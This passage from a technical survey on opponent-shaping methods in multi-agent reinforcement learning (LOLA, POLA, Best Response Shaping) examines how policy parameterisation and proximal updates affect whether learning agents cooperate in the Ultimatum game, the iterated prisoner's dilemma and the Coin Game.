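Training against the detective alone again led to extortion. In a six-round IPD, where an exact search replaced the detective, the agents learned to defect first and then copy the opponent. In the Coin Game, they exploited opponents that replied rationally, and they did not cooperate with copies of themselves.

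Aghajohari and colleagues therefore added a self-play term, which improves the agent's return against an exact copy of itself. With this term, the agents learned tit-for-tat in the IPD. In a symmetric game, the term is equivalent to training two agents to maximise their joint return, so this result does not show that a long prediction is enough to make purely self-interested agents cooperate.

Best Response Shaping compared its agents in the Coin Game with POLA, a version of LOLA that predicts updates with a penalty for moving far from the current policy. It also tested each trained agent against an opponent that searched over simulated games to approximate a best reply. This opponent cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agents but exploited the POLA agents, earning more than it would have from full cooperation. Best Response Shaping agents earned 0.33 against themselves, compared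 with 0.23 for POLA agents and 0.34 for two unconditional cooperators. Against an opponent that always took every coin, POLA agents did better, earning −0.03 compared with −0.11 for Best Response Shaping agents. These scores are averages over three training runs for Best Response Shaping and six for POLA.

### How far ahead should an agent look?

A longer prediction is better if agent 1 wants to exploit an opponent that really is a naive learner. In the IPD, one-step LOLA earns little more than its naive opponent, while methods that account for many updates can take nearly all of the gain. Looking further ahead can also help agents reach an outcome they both prefer, as in the Logistic Game, and can reveal weaknesses that only an opponent with time to optimise would exploit.

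When two agents both anticipate each other's learning, looking one or two steps ahead can be enough for them to cooperate. Looking further ahead with a naive model of the opponent makes things worse, because the real opponent doesn't learn the way the model assumes. The successful long-horizon methods either model how the other agent actually learns or also train against opponents as they currently are.

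The number of steps is also a poor measure of how far a policy moves, since one step at a high learning rate can change it more than several at a low rate. Cooijmans and colleagues note that the meaning of the meta-discount also changes with the learning rate, and with how parameters encode the policies.

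## Why does the prediction depend on how a policy is written down?

LOLA predicts that the opponent will move its parameters by one gradient step. How much that step changes the opponent's behaviour depends on the parameterisation, which is how the policy is encoded in numbers such as probabilities, log-odds or network weights. Two encodings of the same policy generally lead to different policies after the step, and this can determine whether LOLA agents learn to cooperate.

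### How an encoding changes a gradient step

Suppose that the old parameters $\theta$ are a smooth function of new parameters $\phi$, with Jacobian $J = \partial\theta/\partial\phi$. By the chain rule, the gradient in the new parameters is $J^\top \nabla_\theta V$. A step of size $\delta$ along it changes $\theta$ by about $\delta\, JJ^\top \nabla_\theta V$, whereas the same step size in the old parameters changes $\theta$ by $\delta\, \nabla_\theta V$. The matrix $JJ^\top$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces such disagreements to a measure of distance that is implicit in the gradient step but is left out when the parameters are changed.

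Changing the encoding does limited harm to a naive learner. If $J$ is invertible, a small step still raises the agent's return, and the gradient vanishes at the same policies in both encodings. An agent that learns alone and has only one optimum to find will eventually reach it in either encoding. With two learners and several equilibria, however, a change in their relative speeds can also change which equilibrium they reach.

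LOLA is more exposed. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the matrices for the two agents. The update of Foerster and colleagues, translated back into the old parameters, is then approximately

$$\delta\, J_1J_1^\top \Big[ \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)\, J_2J_2^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1 \Big].$$

Agent 1's encoding multiplies the whole bracket. Agent 2's encoding enters only the shaping term, so it changes the balance between agent 1's immediate interest and its influence on agent 2. If agent 1 has a single parameter, agent 2's encoding can reverse the direction in which that parameter moves, while agent 1's own encoding can change only the speed.

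### The Ultimatum game in log-odds

The Ultimatum game shows such a reversal. As before, the proposer makes a fair offer with probability $p$ and the responder accepts an unfair one with probability $q$. Hutter uses the log-odds $a = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ as parameters. When $a$ rises by a small amount, $p$ rises by $p(1-p)$ times that amount, so every derivative with respect to $a$ gains a factor of $p(1-p)$. Similarly, every derivative with respect to $b$ gains a factor of $q(1-q)$.

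The responder's own gradient contains one derivative with respect to $b$. The response and shaping terms also contain two derivatives with respect to $a$, one for the size of the proposer's step and one for the effect of that step on the returns. To first order in $\eta$, the LOLA gradient is therefore

$$q(1-q)\Big[\, 2(1-p) - \eta\, p^2(1-p)^2\, (50 - 32q) \Big].$$

At $p = q = 0.5$ this comes to $0.25 - 0.531\eta$, compared with $1 - 34\eta$ when the parameters are probabilities.

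| At $p = q = 0.5$ | Probabilities | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | 1 | 0.25 |
| Response to the predicted step | $-2\eta$ | $-0.031\eta$ |
| Shaping term | $-32\eta$ | $-0.5\eta$ |
| Predicted $p$ after one step, $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.600 | 0.506 |
| Responder's gradient, $\eta = 0.1$ | −2.4 | +0.197 |
| Rate above which it learns to refuse | 0.029 | 0.471 |

With $\eta = 0.1$, the responder learns to accept unfair offers when policies are written as log-odds, and to refuse them in the other encoding. The policies, payoffs and look-ahead rate are the same in both cases, but the proposer's predicted step is much shorter in log-odds, too short to make refusing worthwhile.

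A larger rate fixes this case. At $p = 0.5$, a rate of 1.6 in log-odds has the same effect as 0.1 in probabilities, because $p^2(1-p)^2$ is 1/16. But the conversion factor changes with the current policy, from 16 at $p = 0.5$ to 39 at $p = 0.2$ and 443 at $p = 0.05$, so no single rate in log-odds reproduces a fixed rate in probabilities.

The encoding also affects where learning ends. Suppose both agents start at one half, the proposer is naive, and both take small steps. With $\eta = 0.1$ and probabilities as parameters, acceptance falls, the proposer moves towards fair offers, and the agents reach the fair split. With log-odds as parameters and the same $\eta$, the responder's gradient is positive for every pair of policies, and the agents end at the unfair split, as two naive learners would. Raising $\eta$ helps from many starting points but not all. When nearly all offers are unfair and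 they are usually accepted, the factor $p^2$ almost removes the shaping term, and the responder learns to accept. At Hutter's rate of $\eta = 1$, a responder with $q = 0.5$ learns to refuse only if $p$ is roughly between 0.3 and 0.9.

### Where LOLA fails in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the IPD with memory-one policies and exact gradients. In their version, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and adds $f$ points to a pot that the two agents share equally. The game is a social dilemma when the cooperation factor $f$ is between 1 and 2. At $f = 4/3$, the payoffs match those in Foerster and colleagues' game after rescaling and adding a constant.

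A higher $f$ makes reciprocity easier to learn. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by $1 - f/2$ and raises the other agent's by $f/2$. Ignoring discounting, the degree of reciprocity needed to make cooperation worthwhile is therefore $2/f - 1$, which falls from 0.82 at $f = 1.1$ to 0.25 at $f = 1.6$.

They trained pairs of LOLA agents 20 times in each setting, starting from policies that cooperated about half the time in every state. A pair counted as having found tit-for-tat if its average reward exceeded 80% of the social optimum and both agents cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the opponent defected. They call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and the second is lenient. An agent that always returns cooperation and cooperates 64% of the time after a defection has a degree of reciprocity of 0.36, which is too low for its opponent to earn more by cooperating than by defecting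 at $f = 4/3$.

The experiment compared three ways of encoding a policy. The first, called a tabular policy, stored the log-odds of cooperating in each state. The second used a neural network. The third applied an invertible change of basis to the tabular policy, so it could represent every policy the first could. The table below gives the average probability, at the end of training, of cooperating after mutual cooperation.

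| Cooperation factor $f$ | Reciprocity needed | Tabular | Neural network | Changed basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Tabular LOLA found tit-for-tat in every run at every $f$ above 1. With neural networks, LOLA defected at low values of $f$ and had mixed results at 4/3, which corresponds to the original experiments. With the changed basis, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. POLA agents found tit-for-tat far more often in both encodings.

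Slow learning is unlikely to explain these failures. Zhao and colleagues tuned LOLA's learning rate and look-ahead rate, changing each until the results stopped improving, and reported the best settings. If the new encodings had only slowed learning, higher rates should have compensated. They did not try every combination, so they may have missed settings that work.

The change of basis is simple enough to show what goes wrong. Let $z_s$ be agent 1's log-odds of cooperating in state $s$, where the states are the four previous outcomes and the start of the game. In the new encoding,

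$$z_{CD} = \theta_{CD}, \qquad z_s = \theta_s - 2\,\theta_{CD} \quad \text{for the other four states.}$$

The parameter for the state in which agent 1 cooperated and agent 2 defected now affects all five states. Agent 2 uses the mirror image. If $g_s$ is the gradient that agent 1 would follow in log-odds, a step in the new parameters changes $z_s$ in each of the other four states by

$$\delta\Big( g_s + 4\sum_{t \ne CD} g_t - 2 g_{CD} \Big).$$

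Only the first term differs between these four states, and the other two terms are usually larger. Agent 1's probabilities of cooperating in these states therefore tend to rise or fall together, while its probability of cooperating after CD tends to move the opposite way. But tit-for-tat requires agent 1 to cooperate after DC and defect after DD.

The learned policies fit this explanation. At $f = 1.33$, the agents cooperated with probability 0.96 after CD and almost never in the other states. Since they defected from the start, they hardly ever reached CD, so in practice they defected unconditionally. At $f = 1.6$, the average probabilities were 0.87 after CD and 0.10 elsewhere. Probably two of the 20 runs ended in the opposite policy, which cooperates everywhere except after CD. That policy cooperates even after mutual defection, so it is not tit-for-tat either.

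### Networks that behave alike but learn differently

Even two networks with the same architecture and the same policy can learn differently if their weights differ. Zhao and colleagues applied a single LOLA update to each of two such networks, and the resulting probabilities of cooperation differed widely.

Some differences between such networks don't affect the prediction. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the example of swapping two hidden units. The swap relabels the weights and their gradients in the same way, so both networks still have the same policy after a gradient step. Rescaling the weights, however, can make the policies differ after the step. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines cases where a network uses two sets of weights only through their product. Multiplying one set by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ leaves the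 output unchanged, but it divides the gradient of the first set by $c$ and multiplies that of the second by $c$.

A policy with two weights shows the effect. Let the log-odds of cooperating be $uw$. The agent cooperates with probability 0.731 both when $u = w = 1$ and when $u = 0.1$ and $w = 10$. Suppose both versions take one gradient step towards defection, where the learning rate times the slope of the return with respect to the log-odds is −0.01. The balanced version moves to $u = w = 0.99$ and cooperates with probability 0.727. The unbalanced version moves to $u = 0$ and $w = 9.999$ and cooperates with probability 0.5.

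Trained networks are usually less lopsided than this example. In the eight public models Kim examined, balancing the paired weights required scaling factors between about 0.84 and 1.08.

### Opponent modelling leaves the step undefined

An agent that can read its opponent's parameters knows how the opponent encodes its policy. If it sees only actions, it can at best recover the policy itself, which isn't enough to determine the opponent's gradient step. Zhao and colleagues therefore call LOLA ill-specified in this setting.

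Foerster and colleagues' maximum-likelihood estimate does not remove the ambiguity, because the modeller must choose an encoding before fitting its parameters. Suppose the responder in the Ultimatum game has seen many offers, half of them fair. It estimates $p = 0.5$ in either encoding. At $\eta = 0.1$, it then learns to refuse if it models the proposer with a probability, and to accept if it uses log-odds. The offers so far do not show which step the real proposer will take, and more data would not help as long as the proposer's policy stays the same.

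The encoding does not always matter in practice. In another experiment at $f = 4/3$, Zhao and colleagues gave LOLA agents tabular policies and varied only the encoding of the opponent model. They fitted the models directly to the opponent's policy, which kept sampling noise out of the comparison. LOLA learned reciprocity with both a tabular model and a neural network. With another change of basis, it mostly defected, cooperating with probability 0.23 even after mutual cooperation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network did little harm because the opponent's predicted step usually goes towards defection in every state, whatever the encoding, whereas the agent's own update depends on second derivatives and is more sensitive to encoding.

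An agent can also avoid using the opponent's parameters by predicting the opponent's beliefs instead. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) does this for games with hidden roles. The agent predicts how its actions will change another player's beliefs about the agent's role, and differentiates through Bayes' rule instead of a gradient step. Given the current belief and the probability of the action under each role, Bayes' rule yields a single next belief, so the modeller does not have to choose how to encode the opponent's policy. The method assumes that the other player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it shapes beliefs within a game rather than how a policy changes through training.

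### What a natural gradient would repair

The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998, measures the length of a step by its effect on the policy. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how fast the KL divergence from the current policy grows as the parameters change. The opponent's predicted step becomes $\eta F^{-1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$.

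In the Ultimatum game, $F$ is $1/(p(1-p))$ if the proposer's parameter is a probability and $p(1-p)$ if it is the log-odds. The predicted step is then $\eta\, p(1-p)(5-8q)$ in probability and $\eta\,(5-8q)$ in log-odds. To first order, both change $p$ by the same amount. The responder's gradient has the sign of

$$2(1-p) - \eta\, p(1-p)(50-32q)$$

in both encodings, and at $p = q = 0.5$ it learns to refuse if $\eta$ is above about 0.118. The contradiction between the two encodings disappears.

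This agreement can fail when the policy is a neural network. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) prove in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* that the natural gradient changes behaviour in the same direction for any two encodings connected by a smooth map with a smooth inverse. No such map connects a table of five numbers to a network with hundreds of weights. The two encodings still agree at ordinary points where each can move the policy in every available direction, but otherwise they can differ. Inverting the Fisher matrix of a large network also takes a lot of computation, so practitioners often keep only its diagonal, and Kim notes that this approximation loses the invariance.

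An invariant prediction can still be wrong. An opponent that follows ordinary gradients learns at a pace that depends on its weights, as the two-weight example showed. A natural-gradient prediction is the same for both versions of the policy in that example, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

The natural gradient's invariance is exact only for very small steps or for linear changes of parameters, including shifts. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that with other encodings, the error depends on the length of the step and the curvature of the map between the parameters. In the Ultimatum game at $p = q = 0.5$, a natural-gradient step with $\eta = 0.1$ takes $p$ to 0.525 in both encodings. With $\eta = 2$, it takes $p$ to 1 in probabilities but only to 0.88 in log-odds. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*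 (Song, Song and Ermon, 2018) makes the learning path depend less on the encoding by correcting each step for curvature.

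## How does a proximal update predict a larger change of policy?

Even with the natural gradient, a long predicted step depends on the parameterisation. In Proximal LOLA (POLA), Zhao and colleagues handle long steps by replacing slope extrapolation with an optimisation problem. Agent 1 works out which policy the opponent would choose if it wanted a higher return but was penalised for every change in its behaviour.

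### The proximal operator

A proximal update maximises a function minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point. For a return $V$ and current parameters $\theta$, the result is

$$\operatorname{prox}(\theta) = \arg\max_{\phi}\Big[\, V(\phi) - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\|\phi - \theta\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for candidate parameters, $\|\phi-\theta\|^2$ is their squared distance from the current ones, and $\lambda$ determines how cheap it is to move.

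An ordinary gradient step solves a simplified version of this problem. Replace $V(\phi)$ by its first-order approximation $V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top(\phi - \theta)$. The slope of the whole expression is then $\nabla V(\theta) - (\phi-\theta)/\lambda$, which is zero at

$$\phi = \theta + \lambda \nabla V(\theta).$$

This is a gradient step with learning rate $\lambda$. Without the approximation, the same calculation gives $\phi = \theta + \lambda \nabla V(\phi)$, where the gradient is taken at the end of the step instead of the beginning.

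The difference matters when $\lambda$ is large. For example, $V(\theta) = -\tfrac12\theta^2$ has its maximum at 0. From $\theta = 1$ with $\lambda = 3$, the gradient step goes to $1 - 3 = -2$, which is further from the maximum than the starting point. The proximal update solves $\phi = 1 - 3\phi$, which gives $\phi = 1/4$.

A penalty on the squared distance between the old and new parameters still depends on how the parameters encode the policy, so POLA penalises the distance between the old and new policies instead.

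### Ideal POLA: one problem inside another

Zhao and colleagues call the exact form of their method ideal POLA. Agent 1 chooses its new parameters $\theta_1'$ by solving

$$\theta_1' = \arg\max_{\phi_1}\Big[\, V_1\big(\phi_1,\, \theta_2'(\phi_1)\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\, D(\pi_{\theta_1} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi_1}) \Big],$$

where the predicted opponent solves a problem of its own:

$$\theta_2'(\phi_1) = \arg\max_{\phi_2}\Big[\, V_2(\phi_1, \phi_2) - \beta_{\text{in}}\, D(\pi_{\theta_2} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi_2}) \Big].$$

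$\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are candidate parameters for the two agents, and $\pi_{\phi_1}$ is the policy that $\phi_1$ produces. $D$ measures how much two policies differ, for example by the KL divergence averaged over states. The weights $\beta_{\text{out}}$ and $\beta_{\text{in}}$ set the penalties for changing agent 1's policy and the opponent's, respectively.

For each candidate $\phi_1$, agent 1 solves the inner problem to find the opponent's reply, then rates the candidate by the return it would earn against that reply. Since the reply depends on $\phi_1$, agent 1 still has a reason to shape it. The penalty resembles the one in some versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also limits how far a policy moves in one update.

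LOLA is a special case of the proximal update. If we replace $D$ in the inner problem with the squared distance between parameters, and $V_2$ with its first-order approximation around $\theta_2$, the opponent's update becomes a naive gradient step with look-ahead rate $\eta = 1/(2\beta_{\text{in}})$. The same two replacements in the outer problem turn agent 1's update into a gradient step that differentiates through the opponent's predicted step, which is LOLA without the Taylor expansion of its objective.

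### Why the encoding drops out

Suppose we replace the opponent's weights $\theta_2$ with different weights that produce the same policy. The return and the penalty in the inner problem depend only on what the agents do, so every candidate policy gets the same score as before and the same one is selected. Agent 1 therefore expects the same reply to each of its own candidates, and the scores in the outer problem don't change either. Replacing $\theta_1$ with equivalent weights makes no difference for the same reason.

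The proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes that each problem has a unique optimum. If two different policies tie for the highest score, the choice between them could depend on the weights. Neural networks always have ties between sets of weights, but these don't matter if the tied weights all give the same policy. For a fair comparison, the encodings must also be able to represent the same policies, because an update cannot choose a policy that its encoding cannot represent.

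### Small and large steps in the Ultimatum game

In the Ultimatum game, the slope of the proposer's return in its probability $p$ of a fair offer is $g = 5 - 8q$, where $q$ is the responder's probability of accepting an unfair one. Let the proposer start at $p = 0.5$, with a KL penalty of weight 1. The penalty for moving to $x$ is

$$D = \tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{x} + \tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{1-x} = -\tfrac12\log\big[4x(1-x)\big],$$

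so the proposer maximises $g x + \tfrac12\log[4x(1-x)]$. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$g + \frac{1}{2x} - \frac{1}{2(1-x)} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac12 + \frac{\sqrt{1+g^2}-1}{2g}.$$

To compare this with gradient steps, we choose learning rates that match the penalty for small changes. Near $p = 0.5$ the penalty is about $2(x-\tfrac12)^2$, which corresponds to a rate of 1/4 in probabilities and 4 in log-odds. The gradient step in probabilities then gives $\tfrac12 + g/4$, and the step in log-odds gives $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

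| Responder's acceptance $q$ | Slope $g$ | Step in probabilities | Step in log-odds | Proximal update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.707 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.993 | 0.910 |

When the responder accepts 60% of unfair offers, the proposer has little reason to change, and the three rules' predictions agree. When the responder refuses all unfair offers, the step in probabilities predicts an impossible probability of 1.75 for a fair offer. The step in log-odds keeps this probability below 1 but leaves almost no unfair offers. The proximal update leaves 9% of them, because the KL penalty grows without limit as the new policy's probability of an action the old policy took approaches zero.

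The rules also give different estimates of the responder's influence. At $q = 0$, the predicted $p$ falls by 2 per unit increase in $q$ for a step in probabilities, by 0.05 for a step in log-odds and by 0.13 for the proximal update. The shaping incentive is proportional to this sensitivity, so an error in predicting a large policy change can make agent 1 try much too hard to influence its opponent, or hardly try at all. Capping the impossible prediction of 1.75 at 1 would not help, because small changes in $q$ would then have no predicted effect.

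The proximal update predicts 0.91 however we encode the proposer's policy, but that prediction can still be wrong. A proposer that takes a gradient step in log-odds at a rate of 4 will move to 0.993. The prediction also depends on the weight $\beta_{\text{in}}$, which divides the slope. At $q = 0$, a weight of 10 gives 0.62 and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.99. As the weight approaches zero, the predicted policy approaches the opponent's best reply, so a very low weight could bring back the extortion that appears when agents look many naive steps ahead.

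The responder can now solve the outer problem. Starting from $p = q = 0.5$ with both weights at 1, it compares candidates as follows:

| Candidate $q$ | Predicted $p$ | Responder's return | Penalty | Return minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 3.83 | 0 | 3.83 |
| 0.40 | 0.79 | 4.14 | 0.02 | 4.12 |
| 0.27 | 0.85 | 4.35 | 0.12 | 4.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 4.50 | 0.51 | 3.98 |

The best candidate is about 0.27, so the responder cuts its acceptance of unfair offers almost in half in one update.

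### Outer POLA keeps one gradient step for the opponent

Solving both problems exactly is rarely possible. Outer POLA, the simpler of two approximations, keeps the outer problem but replaces the opponent's proximal update by LOLA's single naive step:

$$\max_{\phi_1}\Big[\, V_1\big(\phi_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\phi_1,\theta_2)\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_{\theta_1}\|\pi_{\phi_1}) \Big].$$

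Agent 1 starts with $\phi_1 = \theta_1$. It computes the opponent's step against $\phi_1$, differentiates through that step, and takes a small gradient step on $\phi_1$ to increase the penalised return. It repeats this until $\phi_1$ stops changing. Each repetition computes the opponent's step from the original $\theta_2$, so agent 1 never predicts more than one opponent step, however many times it revises $\phi_1$.

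Outer POLA removes the dependence on agent 1's encoding, but the opponent's predicted step still depends on the opponent's encoding. In the Ultimatum game, an outer POLA responder, like a LOLA responder, can therefore learn to refuse or accept unfair offers depending on how it encodes the proposer's policy.

### POLA-DiCE approximates both problems

The second approximation, POLA-DiCE, works from sampled play and uses the DiCE estimator to differentiate through it. It takes $K$ inner steps for the opponent and $M$ outer steps for agent 1:

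1. Set $\phi_1 = \theta_1$.
2. Set $\phi_2 = \theta_2$. Then, $K$ times, simulate a batch of games between $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ and move $\phi_2$ one gradient step up $V_2 - \beta_{\text{in}} D(\pi_{\theta_2}\|\pi_{\phi_2})$.
3. Simulate another batch against the resulting opponent and move $\phi_1$ one gradient step up $V_1 - \beta_{\text{out}} D(\pi_{\theta_1}\|\pi_{\phi_1})$, differentiating through all $K$ inner steps.
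4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until agent 1 has taken $M$ outer steps, and use the final $\phi_1$ as its new policy.

POLA-DiCE therefore predicts a multi-step opponent whenever $K$ is greater than 1, while outer POLA never does. But whereas the $K$ look-ahead steps in LOLA-DiCE represent $K$ successive naive updates, the inner steps in POLA-DiCE are a numerical method for finding one penalised update. The penalty always measures the distance from the opponent's current policy, and with enough small steps, $\phi_2$ converges to the proximal solution.

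POLA-DiCE is the same algorithm as LOLA-DiCE when $M = 1$ and both penalty weights are zero. If $K = 1$ too, it is one-step LOLA-DiCE. The penalties have no effect on the first step of each loop, because the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero when the candidate equals the current policy. So when $K = 1$, the opponent's predicted update is an ordinary gradient step for any value of $\beta_{\text{in}}$, and it still has the encoding problem.

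### Results in the IPD with one round of memory

Zhao and colleagues first tested outer POLA in the IPD experiment where LOLA had failed with neural networks and with a changed basis. They gave the five states equal weight when averaging the KL penalty. Outer POLA found tit-for-tat with both tabular policies and neural networks, and kept most of its success with the changed basis.

The table gives the average probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation, followed by the probability after being defected against (CC / CD).

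| Cooperation factor $f$ | Tabular | Neural network | Changed basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.26 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 1.00 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.23 |
| 1.33 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.99 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 0.30 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 0.99 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.33 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.20 |

The encodings still differ, especially after CD, as expected when a method is only partly invariant. Networks forgive nearly half of all defections at low $f$, whereas tabular LOLA agents never forgive.

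At $f = 4/3$, this punishment is enough to make defection unprofitable. A single defection from mutual cooperation gains the defector 1/3 of a point, but against the average network policy, the defector then loses about 0.65 acts of cooperation before play recovers. Each act is worth 2/3 of a point, so the loss is about 0.43. At $f = 1.1$, the gain is 0.45 and the loss only about 0.30, so an opponent could profit from occasional defections.

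When two networks started with the same policy but different weights, their policies were much more alike after one outer POLA update than after one LOLA update.

### Recurrent networks and the full history

In the next test, policies could depend on every earlier move. The agents used recurrent networks with 64 hidden units, played games of 50 rounds at $f = 1.33$, and estimated their gradients from batches of 2,000 games. Zhao and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds.

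POLA-DiCE agents almost always learned to cooperate with each other and earned close to the maximum return. LOLA-DiCE agents sometimes learned reciprocity, but they often ended in permanent defection. To check that the POLA agents were not cooperating unconditionally, Zhao and colleagues paired them with a program that always defects. The agents defected against it with high probability and earned close to 0, the best possible return against such an opponent.

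Zhao and colleagues tried LOLA-DiCE with seven other look-ahead rates, several settings for the other learning rates, and two look-ahead steps instead of one, but none of these produced cooperation more reliably.

POLA-DiCE took two inner steps at a learning rate of 0.005, while LOLA-DiCE took one at 0.05. If the gradients were of similar size, POLA-DiCE predicted a smaller change in the opponent, and its advantage in this experiment came mainly from the outer loop, where it took 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that adding outer steps mattered more than adding inner ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing one's own update proximally, but weaker evidence that predicting the opponent's learning further ahead helps.

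### The Coin Game and constant defectors

In the Coin Game, POLA-DiCE used two inner steps at a rate of 0.02 and again 200 outer steps. Two agents that collect only their own colour average about 1/3 of a point per step on the 3 × 3 grid, and POLA-DiCE agents came close to that score. Coins of their own colour also made up a larger share of what they collected than for LOLA-DiCE agents. They earned close to 0 against a program that always takes the shortest path to the coin, whatever its colour, so they stopped cooperating when the opponent did not reciprocate.

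LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to take every coin, and their later training was unstable. These results are not comparable with those of the original LOLA experiments, where about 80% of the coins taken by agents with access to each other's parameters were the right colour. The original program contained errors, one of which always gave the red agent the coin in a tie, and Zhao and colleagues report that these errors make the old results irreproducible. They also used shorter games, larger networks and a different gradient estimator.

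In Aghajohari and colleagues' later comparison with Best Response Shaping, POLA agents cooperated less, earning only about two-thirds of what unconditional cooperators earn.

### Predicting from observed actions

Because ideal POLA depends only on policies, an agent that sees its opponent's actions can choose any encoding for its opponent model. Zhao and colleagues tested this first in the IPD, using different encodings. Their POLA agents took one outer step per update but 100 to 200 inner steps, which brings the predicted opponent's policy much closer to the proximal solution.

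POLA agents learned the same policy with a tabular model and a neural network model, cooperating with probability 1.00 after CC and 0.05 after CD. With the changed basis that had led LOLA agents to defect, the probabilities were 1.00 and 0.02. There were still too few inner steps for complete invariance, and the probability of cooperating on the first move fell from 0.97 to 0.85 with the changed basis. Unlike the experiments with recurrent networks, this one directly supports the proximal prediction of the opponent, because only the opponent model's encoding varied.

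In the larger games, agents had to learn a model of the opponent from its actions. Results in the full-history IPD were similar to those with known parameters, but agents cooperated slightly less in the Coin Game, probably because the model was noisy. Agent 1 still needed the opponent's rewards and a simulator of the game.

Lee and colleagues had less success with another version, which builds on outer POLA and learns an opponent model. In their 2026 tournament, it earned little more in IPD self-play than naive learning did.

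### Simulated games, memory and penalty weights

With two inner steps and 200 outer steps, POLA-DiCE simulates 1.2 million games of 50 rounds to update one agent's policy once. Each outer step takes three batches of games, for a total of 600 batches, while a one-step LOLA-DiCE update takes two. Zhao and colleagues compare the methods by outer steps rather than full updates, because agent 1 keeps the policy changes from its outer steps. POLA-DiCE uses only 1.5 times as many games per outer step. Opponent modelling adds another 200 batches of real play between updates.

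Training repeatedly on the same batch was an attempt to reduce the number of games needed. When the outer loop did this, agents learned reciprocity much less consistently.

Memory limits the number of inner steps, because agent 1 has to store all of them to differentiate through them. More steps force the agent to use smaller batches, which make the gradients noisier. With opponent modelling in the Coin Game, four inner steps worked better than two, but using more than four brought no further improvement.

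The method also adds two penalty weights and the number of outer steps as hyperparameters. In the full-history IPD, changing $\beta_{\text{out}}$ from 30 to 200 made little difference. The results were more sensitive to $\beta_{\text{in}}$ and the inner learning rate, which together determine the prediction of the opponent. With only two inner steps, the agent does not reach the proximal solution, so the opponent's predicted policy depends on the learning rate.

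Each run took 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor in the full-history IPD and about 24 hours in the Coin Game. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) trained POLA in the Coin Game in 8 hours on a faster processor. Their own method, which shapes the opponent's estimates of how good its actions are, took 2 hours. They also tried grids from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7, where an agent has to plan several moves to retaliate. No POLA run on these grids met their strictest standard for reciprocity, which required good returns in self-play and small losses against an agent that always defects. They kept the POLA settings designed for the 3 × 3 grid, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

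### Two POLA agents still mispredict each other

In POLA, agent 1 models an opponent that solves only the inner problem, improving its own return without trying to shape another agent's learning. In self-play, the real opponent also solves the outer problem, so its update differs from the one agent 1 predicted. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that POLA is not consistent in this sense.

The Ultimatum game shows how large the error can be. Suppose both agents use ideal POLA with weights of 1, starting from $p = q = 0.5$. The responder chooses $q = 0.27$, as calculated above, because it expects the proposer to become fairer. But the proposer lowers $p$ to about 0.17 because it expects the responder to accept more often if unfair offers become more common, since each acceptance then matters more to the responder's return.

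| | Responder's prediction | Proposer's prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fair offer, $p$ | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Probability of accepting an unfair one, $q$ | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Responder's return | \$4.35 | – | about \$1.30 |
| Proposer's return | – | \$6.06 | about \$2.60 |

Before the update, the responder earned \$3.00 and the proposer \$4.50, so the update leaves both worse off. If each had made a plain proximal update, treating the other as fixed, both would have moved to 0.71 and earned \$3.95 and \$5.19. This first update does not determine where learning ends, but it shows the same arrogance as in the Tandem game, with larger steps.

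Part of the error comes from timing, because even a proposer that made a plain proximal update would respond to the responder's old policy, $q = 0.5$, and move to 0.71 instead of the predicted 0.85. In the IPD, such errors evidently do not prevent POLA agents from learning to cooperate.

The consistent update rules in *COLA* would correct the model of the opponent, but they would still depend on the parameterisation because *COLA* defines consistency in terms of gradient steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest an invariant version of COLA as future work. In that version, each agent's inner problem would have to contain the other's outer problem.

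## What do real learners do that the predicted step leaves out?

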